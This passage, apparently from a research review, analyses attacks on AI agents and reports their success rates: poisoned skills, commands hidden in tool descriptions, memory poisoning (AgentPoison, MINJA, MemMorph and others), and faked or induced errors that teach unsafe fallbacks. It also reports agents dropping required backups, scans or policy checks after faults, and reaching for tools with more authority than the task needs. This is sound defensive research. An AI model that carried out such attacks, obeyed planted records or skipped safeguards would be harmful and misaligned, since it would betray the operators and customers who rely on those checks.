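| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
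| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% |

Either outcome occurred in 11.6% to 33.5% of runs, and the agent ran the harmful code in 2.3% to 27.1%. The two measures can differ a lot. For example, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code produced harmful code in 144 cases but ran it in only 25. In the other 119, a user could have noticed the problem before running the code, or run it without noticing.

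The lowest rates for both outcomes are misleading because Qu and colleagues count runs that ended in technical errors, such as timeouts, as failed attacks. Codex had the lowest rate, 11.6%, but 61% of its runs ended in such errors. Among the 417 runs that finished, the rate was about 30%. The same calculation for MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands raises the share of runs that executed harmful code from 25.5% to about 72%. These adjusted figures are rough, since the runs that ended in errors may have differed from those that finished.

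### Which examples worked, and did they beat commands?

The most successful skills resembled routine setup work. With Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 18 of the 25 executions (72%) involved tampering with software sources or other configuration, although such skills made up 53% of the collection. Sonnet ran none of the 82 skills for sending data out over the network and none of the 48 meant to give an attacker lasting access. Only one skill in the collection worked on all three models in Claude Code, and it made a short change to the settings of a package manager, a program that installs other software. This fits the earlier guess that an agent is more likely to copy a plausible convention than an obviously destructive action.

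Qu and colleagues also compared poisoned documentation with plain commands, but only for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The commands told the agent to take an extra action after finishing the task. The agent executed none of the 1,070 commands, compared with 25 (2.3%) of the harmful payloads in the documentation. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small in absolute terms.

Commands injected into skills can still work. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, tested 139 combinations of a task and an injected command. Without any added defence, Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code attempted the harmful action in 36.0% of cases. In OpenCode, another framework, the rate was 52.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12.2% for Nvidia's Nemotron. Fujinuma and colleagues used an older Sonnet model and counted attempts, so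 their 36% is not directly comparable with Qu and colleagues' zero. Their commands also came from a benchmark in which each command is designed to fit the skill's context. Qu and colleagues' result for plain commands may therefore mostly reflect how crude those commands were.

### The same model in two frameworks

Moving a model from Claude Code to OpenHands made harmful execution much more common. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 26 cases (2.4%) in Claude Code and 290 (27.1%) in OpenHands. In 219 of those 290 cases, the model had refused when given the same skill in Claude Code. Claude Code reviews permissions and restricts access to files, whereas OpenHands, as Qu and colleagues tested it, relied on the model to reject harmful content.

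They conclude that the framework matters a lot for weakly aligned models (those with less safety training) and hardly at all for strongly aligned ones. Their evidence is that only five skills led Sonnet to refuse in Claude Code but led to execution in OpenHands.

The table doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. Sonnet's execution rate rose from 2.3% (25 cases) in Claude Code to 10.7% (115 cases) in OpenHands. Even if every skill that Sonnet ran in Claude Code, and every one that ended in an error there, also succeeded in OpenHands, at least 78 of the 115 must have been cases where Sonnet wrote harmful code in Claude Code but didn't run it. The framework seems to have mattered for Sonnet too, mainly by affecting whether it ran the code it wrote.

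The comparison can't show which feature of Claude Code made the difference, since the two frameworks differ in many ways. The refusal category also includes more than outright refusals. In one published case that Qu and colleagues counted as a refusal, GLM-4.7 responded that it lacked permission to read the input file and that the skill's configuration work didn't match the request, then asked for clarification. The response prevented the harm, but the result might have been different if a user had answered the question and granted permission.

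### Did the agents imitate the examples?

The experiment shows that poisoned skills can lead agents to run harmful code, but it is less clear that the agents did so by imitating examples. A skill can contain complete scripts as well as documentation, and an agent may just run one of those scripts. The formal definition of success covers both possibilities, because it requires only that the harmful actions take place.

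Some of the published responses look more like the second. In one, Sonnet reported that it had processed the skill and listed the files that "the skill creates". Sonnet doesn't seem to have used an example as a model for new code. A later paper, *PhantomSkill* (2026), cites the experiment as evidence that a skill's auxiliary resources can deceive agents into executing malicious scripts, which is also different from claiming that agents imitate examples.

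To separate the effect of the example from that of the runnable files, an experimenter could remove the files, leave only the worked example, and ask the agent for something similar but not identical. If the agent wrote new code that included the harmful part, it would have copied that part from the example. A matching skill with a clean example would show how often the agent made the same mistake anyway. Qu and colleagues also disguised the harmful content in several ways at once and didn't test each disguise separately, so some of the examples' success may be due to the surrounding text.

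The rates also apply only after a user has installed the skill and the agent has chosen and loaded it for the task. SkillsMP, one public marketplace, listed more than 631,000 skills when Qu and colleagues wrote their paper, so most malicious skills may never reach a given user. However, an attacker could refine skills against the target agents, which Qu and colleagues didn't do. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a system that tested each malicious skill in a sandbox and revised it up to three times if it failed. More than 92% of the skills with harmful code eventually worked, wherever the code was, including in code blocks within the documentation. This again tested whether harmful code ran, not whether agents imitated an example.

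Some evidence from newer models suggests that worked examples of tool calls matter. In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) removed a usage guide containing one such example from malicious skills. Harmful effects with DeepSeek Pro fell by about 8 percentage points on one benchmark and 6 on another. The guide also contained ordinary instructions, so the example may not explain the whole drop.

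### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers have published malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace from which the agent OpenClaw can install skills. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. It published the results in February 2026 in *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

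Other counts differ widely. Guo and colleagues cite one security company that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, and another that attributed 1,184 malicious skills to a coordinated campaign. All these counts measure what attackers published, not how many people the skills harmed.

These attacks mostly relied on commands. In 335 of the first 341 cases, the documentation said that the skill needed another program and explained how to install it. That program was malware that could steal passwords and other sensitive data. Guo and colleagues later collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them used the same kind of fake requirement. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so it reflects a few busy attackers more than the full range of possible attacks.

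Two of the skills that Koi found instead contained a working search function with a harmful line in the middle, which ran whenever someone used the skill as intended. This is closer to what Qu and colleagues tested, but the harmful line was in the skill's own program, so the agent didn't have to copy anything. None of the campaigns that Koi or Guo and colleagues describe in detail depended on an agent imitating a usage example. The incident therefore shows that attackers can get malicious skills into a marketplace, but not that they have used poisoned examples in practice.

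ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One offered advice on banks and brokers. Its instructions were to fetch a list of products from the publisher's server and always use the links provided, which earned the publisher a commission. This was also a command, but its effect resembled that of a poisoned argument, because the agent gave seemingly ordinary advice that contained a value chosen by someone else. The publisher could also change the links at any time after installation.

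### Tool descriptions, and a missing experiment

Commands hidden in tool descriptions are better studied than poisoned examples. *MCPTox*, which is based on 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers, tests attacks in which the description of an attacker's tool contains instructions to misuse a legitimate one. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, and in 72.8% for the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

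The attacks succeeded most often, at an average rate of 46.7%, when the command changed one argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Commands to call a different tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user's request matched the attacker's tool, and in 26.7% when the command took effect during some other task. The researchers suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the agent is still calling the tool the user's request requires. If the same is true of examples, a wrong value may be more likely to spread than a wrong choice of tool.

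The wording of the command mattered too. The researchers took harmful commands that another benchmark, InjecAgent, places in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, followed them in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the commands written for MCPTox. The MCPTox commands specified when the agent should act and gave a plausible reason. An example that pairs a request with a call also shows when to act, though it usually doesn't give a reason.

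The MCPTox figures can't show whether commands work better than examples, because MCPTox and Qu and colleagues measure success differently. In MCPTox, an attack succeeds when the model writes the harmful tool call, and the rate leaves out invalid outputs. Qu and colleagues' execution rate requires the harmful code to run, and includes technical errors in the total.

No published test appears to have poisoned only the example field of a tool definition. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) comes close. It varies which fields contain harmful wording in tools that web pages offer to agents, while keeping the scenario and the harmful action the same. The fields it tests are the description, the schema, the tool's name and a hint that the tool only reads data. Poisoning only the description succeeded in 93% of cases on average, and poisoning both the description and the schema in 60%. *MCP-38*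 (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, warns that attackers can use any field in a schema. Its list of common cases includes types, default values and titles, but not examples.

For the refund agent, the experiment would need three versions of `check_refund`: one with no sample arguments, one with samples covering all three reasons, and one with only "damaged" samples. The version without samples is necessary because the agent might sometimes choose the wrong reason anyway. If the agent chose "damaged" for unwanted items more often with the third version than with the other two, the third version's samples would be the cause. Each of them would still be correct on its own, because the field contains only the arguments, not the customer's request.

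## What happens when an agent retrieves past runs as examples?

People write the examples in a prompt, tool or skill before the agent starts work, so someone can in principle check them first. An agent with a memory collects examples while it works. A bad example can enter the collection during any task, including one that a stranger requested, and the agent may then produce more like it.

### From one run to the next

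Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe memory as a set M of pairs (q, R), where q is a past request and R is a record of how the agent handled it. A new request sets off four steps:

1. Software searches M for past requests that resemble the new one.
2. It adds the best matches, (q₁, R₁), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), to the prompt as demonstrations.
3. The agent handles the new request with those runs as a guide.
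4. If the run seems to have succeeded, the software stores it too, and M becomes M ∪ {(q, R_q)}.

The search compares requests by their words, their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or both. These methods can find a similar request, but they don't measure whether the agent handled it correctly.

Suppose the refund agent stores its runs in this way, including the one where it refunded an unwanted lamp as damaged. No tool reported an error, so the software saves that run as a success. A week later, another customer wants to return a rug that clashes with the sofa. The software retrieves the lamp run, the agent again gives damage as the reason, and the shop pays the refund. The memory now contains two such runs, and the software may retrieve both for the next customer with an unwanted item.

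This can happen without an attack on the shop. The fourth step is supposed to keep bad runs out, but it only removes runs that fail the test of success. If that test is whether customers say they are satisfied, a run that gave a customer money they weren't owed will probably pass.

Not every memory stores whole runs. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, uses a more general description:

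Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of session t, and U is whatever the software does with it, such as extracting facts or merging entries. The attacker in this benchmark alters a tool result but not the users' requests, the memory software or any later tool results. Because the altered result is part of τₜ, it can still enter the memory and influence later sessions.

### Storage, retrieval and imitation

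A planted record does harm only if the software stores it, retrieves it for a relevant request, and the agent then acts differently because of it. The overall probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(action changes | retrieved)

To affect the agent's behavior, a poisoned record must be stored, retrieved, and then acted on. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each stage works about 73% of the time overall. Even if the record is always stored and retrieved, the attack fails if the agent ignores it.

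Studies often measure only one or two of these probabilities and call the result a success rate. The last probability is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison with a clean memory.

### How a bad record gets into the store

The earliest of these attacks required write access to the memory. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, argue that an attacker could realistically have this access when an outside company hosts the memory or the agent draws on sources that anyone can edit. They planted a few entries in the memories or knowledge bases of a driving agent, an agent that answered general questions and an agent that handled medical records. Each entry contained a trigger and demonstrated a harmful action, such as stopping the car suddenly.

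As in the attacks on prompts, the trigger has to appear in a later user's request. It also has to get the poisoned example retrieved from among thousands of other records, because examples in a memory, unlike those in a fixed prompt, aren't always shown to the model. Chen and colleagues therefore chose triggers that made the search software rate requests containing them as similar to one another and unlike ordinary requests.

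*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither write access nor a trigger in anyone else's request. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all users. In the medical version, the attacker tries to make the agent fetch a different patient's data whenever someone asks about a particular patient.

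The attacker asks about that patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under the other patient's number. The agent accepts the explanation, and the system saves the request with the agent's reasoning. The attacker then sends similar requests with less and less of the explanation. Each time, the system can retrieve the earlier poisoned runs as examples, which helps the agent repeat the mistake. Eventually the agent makes the mistake on an ordinary-looking request, and the system saves that run too.

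MINJA uses the store, retrieve and imitate cycle itself to get its records into the memory. Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's requests led the agent to write the intended false reasoning, which Dong and colleagues count as a successful injection. Two of the agents saved every run. The third, a shopping agent, saved only runs that satisfied the user, which is presumably a weak safeguard when the user is the attacker.

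In the refund shop, a customer could write that an unwanted item counts as damaged under the shop's rules. If the agent believes this, the shop loses the price of one item, and the run becomes a misleading example.

In a MemoryGraft attack, the attacker puts a document, such as a project's README file, where the agent will read it. The document contains code that writes poisoned records into the agent's memory. This works only if the agent runs code that it finds in documents, and anyone who can make an agent do that can probably cause more immediate damage. But the poisoned records can keep doing damage after the attacker has gone, because they remain in memory. Srivastava and He suggest that agents sign the records they create themselves.

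In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of poisoning an agent's memory, writing to it directly and holding a conversation that the memory software then summarised and stored. For each scenario, they planted a supposed fact, a past case and a policy. Only the past case resembles a demonstration, and even it gives a lesson about which tool to use instead of showing a full sequence of calls. *MemMorph* is therefore better evidence about poisoned memory in general than about copied runs.

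### How often did the agents retrieve the records?

The table compares these attacks with a 2026 student project at Stanford University, in which a planted memory contained false information about a user's finances. The figures measure different things, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Study | Retrieval | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All retrieved examples were poisoned in 81.2% of tests | Took the target action in 59.4% of tests with successful retrieval |
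| Dong and colleagues | No separate figure | Wrote the false reasoning for 76.8% of victims' requests |
| Srivastava and He | 47.9% of all retrieved records were poisoned | No figure |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | At least one planted record in 90.5% to 93.8% of tasks, depending on the benchmark | Chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark |
| Stanford student project | Planted memory among the top five in 96.5% of episodes | Gave the false value in 8.8% of episodes |

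A poisoned example that usually works once retrieved can still fail because the agent rarely retrieves it. Chen and colleagues poisoned the memory of the medical agent, running on GPT-3.5, using a trigger chosen by the method from BadChain, the earlier attack on worked reasoning. The poisoned examples filled the retrieved set in only 11.2% of tests, but when they did, the agent took the target action 72.5% of the time. With a trigger designed for retrieval, they filled the set in 98.9% of tests, and the agent then took the target action 97.9% of the time.

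MemoryGraft plants records that resemble common requests and uses no trigger. In the experiment, 10 of the 110 records in memory were poisoned. Srivastava and He wrote 12 ordinary data-analysis requests. The software retrieved 48 records for them, counting repeats, and 23 were poisoned. Random retrieval would have returned about four poisoned records. The agent searched by words and by embeddings and kept the top three matches from each search, so a planted record had to rank highly in only one.

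This test shows that a small number of records can take up a large share of the retrieved examples, but its setup favoured the attack. The malicious note supplied both the 10 poisoned records and the 100 harmless ones they competed with, whereas a real memory might contain better matches. The planted records also paired a question with advice instead of logging a run of tool calls.

Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted unsafe shortcuts, but they don't say how often. The 47.9% figure measures only what reached the prompt, so it would be the same even if the agent had ignored every poisoned record.

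Clean records can crowd out poisoned ones as a memory grows, though not always. Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary requests mixed in with the attack from 25 to 100:

- When the attack swapped one patient for another, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%.
- When it swapped one medication for another, the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%.
- On the shopping task, it barely moved, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

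They suggest that requests about patients are short and similar, so other people's harmless requests match the victim's almost as well as the poisoned ones do. Refund requests are also fairly uniform, so a busy shop whose past runs are mostly correct might be better protected than a specialist service where each request has few close matches.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues planted three MemMorph records among 300 harmless ones, then let the memory grow to 2,000 harmless records without interfering further. By that point the planted records made up about 0.15% of the memory, but the attack still succeeded in 43.1% of tasks, compared with 28.8% for the strongest alternative.

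### How often did the agents act on them?

How often an agent retrieves poisoned examples is a poor guide to how often it acts on them. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, the medical agent used the same type of search software with two different models. Poisoned examples filled the retrieved set in 97.9% of tests with GPT-3.5 and 96.7% with Llama 3. GPT-3.5 then took the target action in 91.7% of cases, and Llama 3 in 7.7%.

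Chen and colleagues also measured the final effect on the agent's surroundings, such as a collision. It occurred in 62.6% of tests on average, more than the roughly 48% (81.2% × 59.4%) expected if it required both retrieval and the target action. The mismatch was largest for the medical agent with Llama 3, which rarely took the target action but showed the final effect in 68.9% of tests. The three measures evidently don't track successive stages of one process. Some harm may have occurred when only some of the retrieved examples were poisoned, or without the target action.

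In MINJA, the success rate averaged 76.8% but varied by task. The agent wrote the false reasoning for 57.0% of requests about the targeted patients and 90.0% of those about the targeted medications. On the shopping task, it did so for 77.4% of requests with GPT-4 and 98.9% with the newer GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions, the rate was 68.9% with both models.

Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false reasoning appeared in the response, whether or not it changed the answer. The poisoned runs also contained a reason for the mistake, much like the planted reasoning step in BadChain. A run with only tool calls, such as a return with "damaged" filled in, contains no such reason, so the agent might be less likely to copy it.

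Performance on other people's requests dropped by an average of less than two percentage points on three of the datasets, which would make the attack difficult to spot from overall accuracy. The average drop was 10 points on the multiple-choice questions, where Dong and colleagues think the agent retrieved too few clean examples.

MemMorph tests the mistake that matters most to the refund shop, which is choosing the wrong tool from two legitimate ones. In one scenario, a passenger complains about a delayed flight. The agent should pass the complaint to staff, but it also has a tool that sends compensation immediately. In another, a customer received a jacket in the wrong colour, and the agent can either exchange it or treat it as a return. A return forces the customer to order again and uses up the order's only chance of an exchange.

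Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested ten models on nine such scenarios from three benchmarks, with 200 tasks in each. Success rates ranged from 50.5%, for GPT-OSS-20B on τ²-Bench (the source of the passenger and jacket scenarios), to 85.9%, for Claude Opus 4.1 on MetaTool. The average across the ten models was about 59% on τ²-Bench, 75% on ToolBench and 78% on MetaTool. The software retrieved planted records about equally often on all three, so the success rate seems to have depended more on what the agent was deciding than on whether it saw the records.

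The main results don't include a test with a clean memory, so it's hard to tell how much of these rates is due to poisoning. Some of the requests are also ambiguous. For example, one user wants to get more value from a blog's content, and the supposedly risky tool adds links that earn money. An agent might reasonably choose that tool without any poisoning.

The weaker attacks in the same comparison offer a rough check on the effect of the planted records, because an agent probably doesn't choose the risky tool much more often with no attack than under a weak one. For Claude Opus 4.1 on ToolBench, an attack through tool descriptions succeeded in 8.1% of tasks and MemMorph in 84.7%, so the planted records almost certainly had a large effect. For GPT-OSS-20B on MetaTool, even the least successful attack reached 55.6%, against 72.6% for MemMorph, so the records may have added fairly little.

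The attack also worked better when the planted records were of different kinds. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues planted three records of the same kind instead of a fact, a past case and a policy, the success rate in one setting fell from 78.6% to 59.4%, and the retrieval rate fell from 93.8% to 81.5%. They suggest that different kinds of record seem to confirm one another independently. An attacker would not have that advantage with a memory that contains only past runs.

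Planting the records through conversation instead of writing them directly lowered the attack's success rate by 9.9 points on average. The filters that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried also reduced the success rate but didn't stop the attack. Each task involved a single choice of tool, so the results don't cover longer chains of tool calls.

### Why did the Stanford assistant ignore most planted memories?

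In the student project, a small model trained by trial and error planted memories in the store of a fictional finance assistant. A typical one gave the wrong monthly rent. A simulated user later asked a simple question, such as how much their rent was. Over 600 episodes, the assistant retrieved the planted memory 96.5% of the time but gave the false value in only 53 answers, or 8.8%.

This is probably partly because the planted memories competed with correct information. The assistant's context also included the user's profile and genuine memories, and in about half of the episodes, some account records. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of episodes with account records and 10.7% of those without, so the records helped, but most attacks failed even without them.

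In a separate test with hand-written false memories, the assistant used the false value in 5 of 18 answers when looking up the facts with a tool was optional, and in 1 of 18 when it was required. The samples are small, but it makes sense that requiring the lookup would reduce errors. A MemMorph agent had no equivalent source for checking which tool was right.

The type of question differed too. A user's rent has one correct value, whereas choosing between two tools often involves judgement, and a plausible past case can change the decision. Even among the financial facts, results ranged from 24% for the size of a pay cheque to zero for a subscription price and a budget goal.

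The attackers also had different strengths. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only records that had already influenced a test agent, so they selected for persuasiveness. The students' attacker could only combine choices from a fixed set of options, and it became much better at getting its memories retrieved than at getting the agent to accept them. In 5.5% of episodes, it planted a value that happened to be true, so those episodes could not count as successes.

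Finally, the planted memories stated facts rather than showing an earlier run to imitate. The assistant had to decide which of two conflicting facts to believe, and a model may handle that differently from following an example. None of the experiments tested this difference directly, so it is unclear how much of the gap it explains.

The refund agent falls between these cases. Like the finance assistant, it has the correct information, because the customer's message states the real reason for the return. But it still has to decide which category the shop would use, and past runs are an obvious place to look. If it retrieves four correct runs and one poisoned one, it may well follow the majority. If all the closest matches are wrong, it has less evidence of the right category.

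### When runs become rules

In some agents, a model reads a batch of past runs and writes a general rule or a skill, which the agent applies to new tasks instead of reusing whole runs. This saves space and can make the lessons more useful, but the rule may leave out the circumstances in which the original action was right.

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested five ways in which this process can go wrong. They represent it as

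M = F(Φ(S, τ)),

where S is the set of runs that the system keeps, τ is the order in which it processes them, Φ(S, τ) is the resulting history and F turns that history into memory. An attacker can write a bad rule directly into M, but can also influence the runs that F receives.

They tested six models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For each type of interference, the table gives an equivalent from the refund shop and the lowest and highest success rates among the six models when they answered in their own words.

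| What changes | Equivalent in the refund shop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Someone writes into memory that all returns count as damaged | 48.2–95.8% |
| The evidence | Invented runs support that rule | 25.2–82.9% |
| The scope | Genuine runs with damaged goods no longer make clear that the rule applies only to damage | 51.7–75.3% |
| The selection | The system keeps the runs with damaged goods and drops most of the others | 66.0–91.3% |
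| The order | The system processes the same genuine runs in a sequence that favours the wrong rule | 43.2–91.1% |

Unlike MemMorph's main results, these rates take account of mistakes that the model would have made anyway. Pan and colleagues counted a question only if the model answered it correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. The success rate is the share of those questions for which the poisoned memory produced the wrong behaviour:

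success rate = (questions that the poisoned memory turned from right to wrong) / (questions answered correctly with no memory and with clean memory)

Averaged over the five types, it ranged from 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 87.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models chose from a list of possible actions instead, the same two models had the lowest and highest averages, at 35.2% and 84.0%. Each model had its own set of eligible questions, so small differences between models don't mean much.

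The last three rows of the table involve no false records. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Pan and colleagues looked more closely at what went wrong:

- **Scope:** The model behaved correctly in 99.4% of cases where the learned rule applied, but in only 26.7% of cases outside its proper scope.
- **Selection:** With the misleading selection of runs, it behaved correctly in 28.8% of cases. With the full collection, it did so in 96.2%, although the full collection also gave it more evidence.
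- **Order:** The harmful sequence produced correct behaviour in 42.1% of cases, compared with 77.5% for random sequences of the same runs.

Checking each run for errors would miss all three problems. An attacker would need unusual access to control which runs a system keeps or the order in which it processes them, but the system itself determines both every day. If the refund shop deletes older runs to save space just after a delivery of broken lamps, the agent could learn from the remaining runs that returns usually involve damage.

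In MemForm, the models described what they would do instead of making live tool calls. Pan and colleagues also built the scenarios around a contrast between a right rule and a tempting wrong one, so the rates measure how easily such interference can mislead a model, but not how often it occurs in practice.

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) turned successful runs into harmful skills. They selected up to 15 runs, across several types of task, in which a particular habit had helped to complete the task. Two existing systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, then wrote skills from those runs. The researchers wanted the skills to recommend the habit in general, including for tasks where it gives the wrong result.

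The tests of the skills used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two language tasks and a programming task. An attack counted as successful if the model got a task wrong that it had previously got right, and the error showed signs of the target habit. The highest success rate was 95.7%, on paraphrase recognition with Trace2Skill, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8%, much worse than guessing. With AutoSkill, the success rate on the same task was 17.9%. On the programming task, which is the closest of the three to an agent's work, the success rate was 30.6% with AutoSkill and 36.6% with Trace2Skill.

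One likely reason for the difference on paraphrases is that Trace2Skill, as tested, put the skill into the context for every task, while AutoSkill retrieved it only when it seemed relevant, so a bad skill could mislead the model only when it was retrieved. With Trace2Skill, the success rate on paraphrases also rose with the number of runs, from 23.5% after five to 73.5% after ten and 95.7% after fifteen.

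The runs were genuine, but the attacker added notes to them that credited the habit for the success. On one language task with AutoSkill, accuracy was 24% under the full attack and 96% without the notes, slightly above the normal 94%. How the attacker chose and arranged the runs across different types of task was just as important on that task. On the programming task, removing the notes made almost no difference. The results therefore don't show that a set of successful runs will usually turn into a bad skill by itself.

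Openly harmful behaviour was less likely to become a skill, because the systems rejected it more often than a habit that is right in one setting and wrong in another. Zhang, He and colleagues made 36 attempts with two earlier attacks, SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution, which put the unwanted behaviour directly into the runs. The systems rejected 24 on safety grounds, kept only part of the behaviour in nine, and produced the complete behaviour in three.

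Deleting a poisoned run may not help once the system has turned it into a rule or skill. According to Zhang, He and colleagues, the skills that SkillJack creates keep working after someone removes the source record, because the system stores them separately. If the refund agent has turned the lamp run into a rule about returns, it could still refund the next unwanted rug after the shop deletes that run. The system would then store that refund as new evidence for the rule.

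## How can an example teach an unsafe fallback, and how can a test reveal it?

A demonstrated fallback is a conditional pattern in a worked example, where a call to tool A returns an error and the agent then does B. An agent that imitates the example does B the next time it meets a similar error. If B is unsafe, the agent still behaves properly until a tool fails, which may take weeks, whereas an agent that has copied a wrong reason code repeats the mistake whenever a similar request arrives.

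### Two endings for the same example

Suppose a customer of the refund shop writes that a teapot arrived chipped. A clean demonstration and a poisoned one can start with the same two calls:

1. `find_order(email: "leo@example.com", item: "teapot")` returns order A-2210, 42.00 euros, delivered three days ago.
2. `check_refund(order_id: "A-2210", reason: "damaged")` returns "timed out".

In the clean version, the agent then calls `queue_for_review` with the order number and a note about the timeout, and tells the customer that a staff member will reply. In the poisoned version, it calls `issue_refund(order_id: "A-2210", amount: 42.00)`. `check_refund` would normally supply the amount, so this version also teaches the agent to use the order price instead.

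The poisoned ending is unsafe because this shop requires the policy check before every payment, but it is easy to mistake for good service. The teapot was chipped, the customer got the money quickly, and the amount matches the price. A developer could have written the example in good faith while the policy check kept timing out and complaints piled up. The same example would follow policy at a shop that chose to pay small refunds unchecked during an outage.

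While `check_refund` works, both versions should produce the same good behaviour, because both show the agent looking up the order and consulting the policy. A timeout acts as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to get an odd phrase into anyone's message. In the attack on household robots by Liu and colleagues, the trigger was similarly a particular object coming into view. The refund agent can carry out the unsafe fallback with the tools it already has.

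### Real, induced and faked errors

The simplest way for the pattern to become active is an ordinary outage, such as a service going down or a network dropping requests, because nobody has to cause it.

An attacker can also cause the failure. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can disrupt a protective service, such as a file backup, a scan for sensitive content or an access check, but can't change the agent's prompts, skills or tool definitions. For instance, an attacker whose application shares a request quota with the agent can use up the quota, so that the scanner rejects the agent's requests while the upload service keeps working. An attacker who controls a low-privileged agent on the same machine could slow the protective service down with heavy but permitted disk or network use. In the refund shop, a dishonest customer would only have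 to submit a claim while the policy check was overloaded.

Finally, someone who controls a tool's replies can report an error when nothing is wrong. If the agent has already learned the fallback from the example, the fake error can be a plain timeout message, and a filter that looks for hidden commands in tool results would find nothing. But an attacker who can forge replies from `check_refund` could skip the fallback and return "refund due", so faking an error makes more sense for someone who can interrupt the replies but can't produce a convincing approval.

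### What agents do without a bad example

Agents sometimes skip a failed check even when no example shows them how. Ma and colleagues measured this in seven models, using 12 task templates for editing files, uploading files and querying databases. Each task had a protective requirement, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. The agents loaded real skills and called working tools. Across 756 runs, the researchers left the tools alone, injected random faults or targeted the protective service. They judged the results by what happened to the files, uploads and queries, not by the agents' reports.

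| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing for any reason | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 84 (33.5%) | None possible |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Targeted faults led to more dropped protections than random ones, partly because the agents encountered them more often. Of the 50 runs in the last column, 39 still completed the task. A developer who checked only whether the report reached its destination would have passed those 39.

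As the first row shows, the agents acted without the required protection in a third of the runs that had no faults. Attributing every missing check to a fallback would therefore overstate the fallback's effect.

The averages also combine very different results across models. Targeted faults raised the rate of missing protection by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with the runs without faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it had fewer chances to because it skipped the protection from the outset in 25 of 36 targeted runs. Several of the seven models are from 2024 or 2025, so 16.5% is a poor estimate for any particular agent today.

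In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues ran four of the models 1,296 times and counted 314 cases in which the agent dropped a protection after a fault. Every case came after the model had read the error and produced a new response, so the agents were replanning rather than finishing a batch of calls they had already sent. In 68 runs, the agent continued without protection even though a verification tool had given it authentic evidence that the check had not succeeded.

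### Reaching for a more powerful tool

Errors also lead agents to use tools with more authority than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can each do the job. Three have ordinary permissions, and the other three have broader access or bypass a safeguard. The ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The agent fails if it uses a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

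Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 failed in fewer than 10%, but it failed more often as errors accumulated. It picked a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

The scenarios closest to the refund shop are the 116 in which the powerful tool skips validation or approval. Failure rates there ranged from 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 87.1% for Qwen3-8B. General safety training didn't reliably help. A model can apparently learn to refuse harmful requests without becoming more careful when it carries out legitimate ones. When Yang, Bu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B extra training against harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

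### Fake errors that give orders

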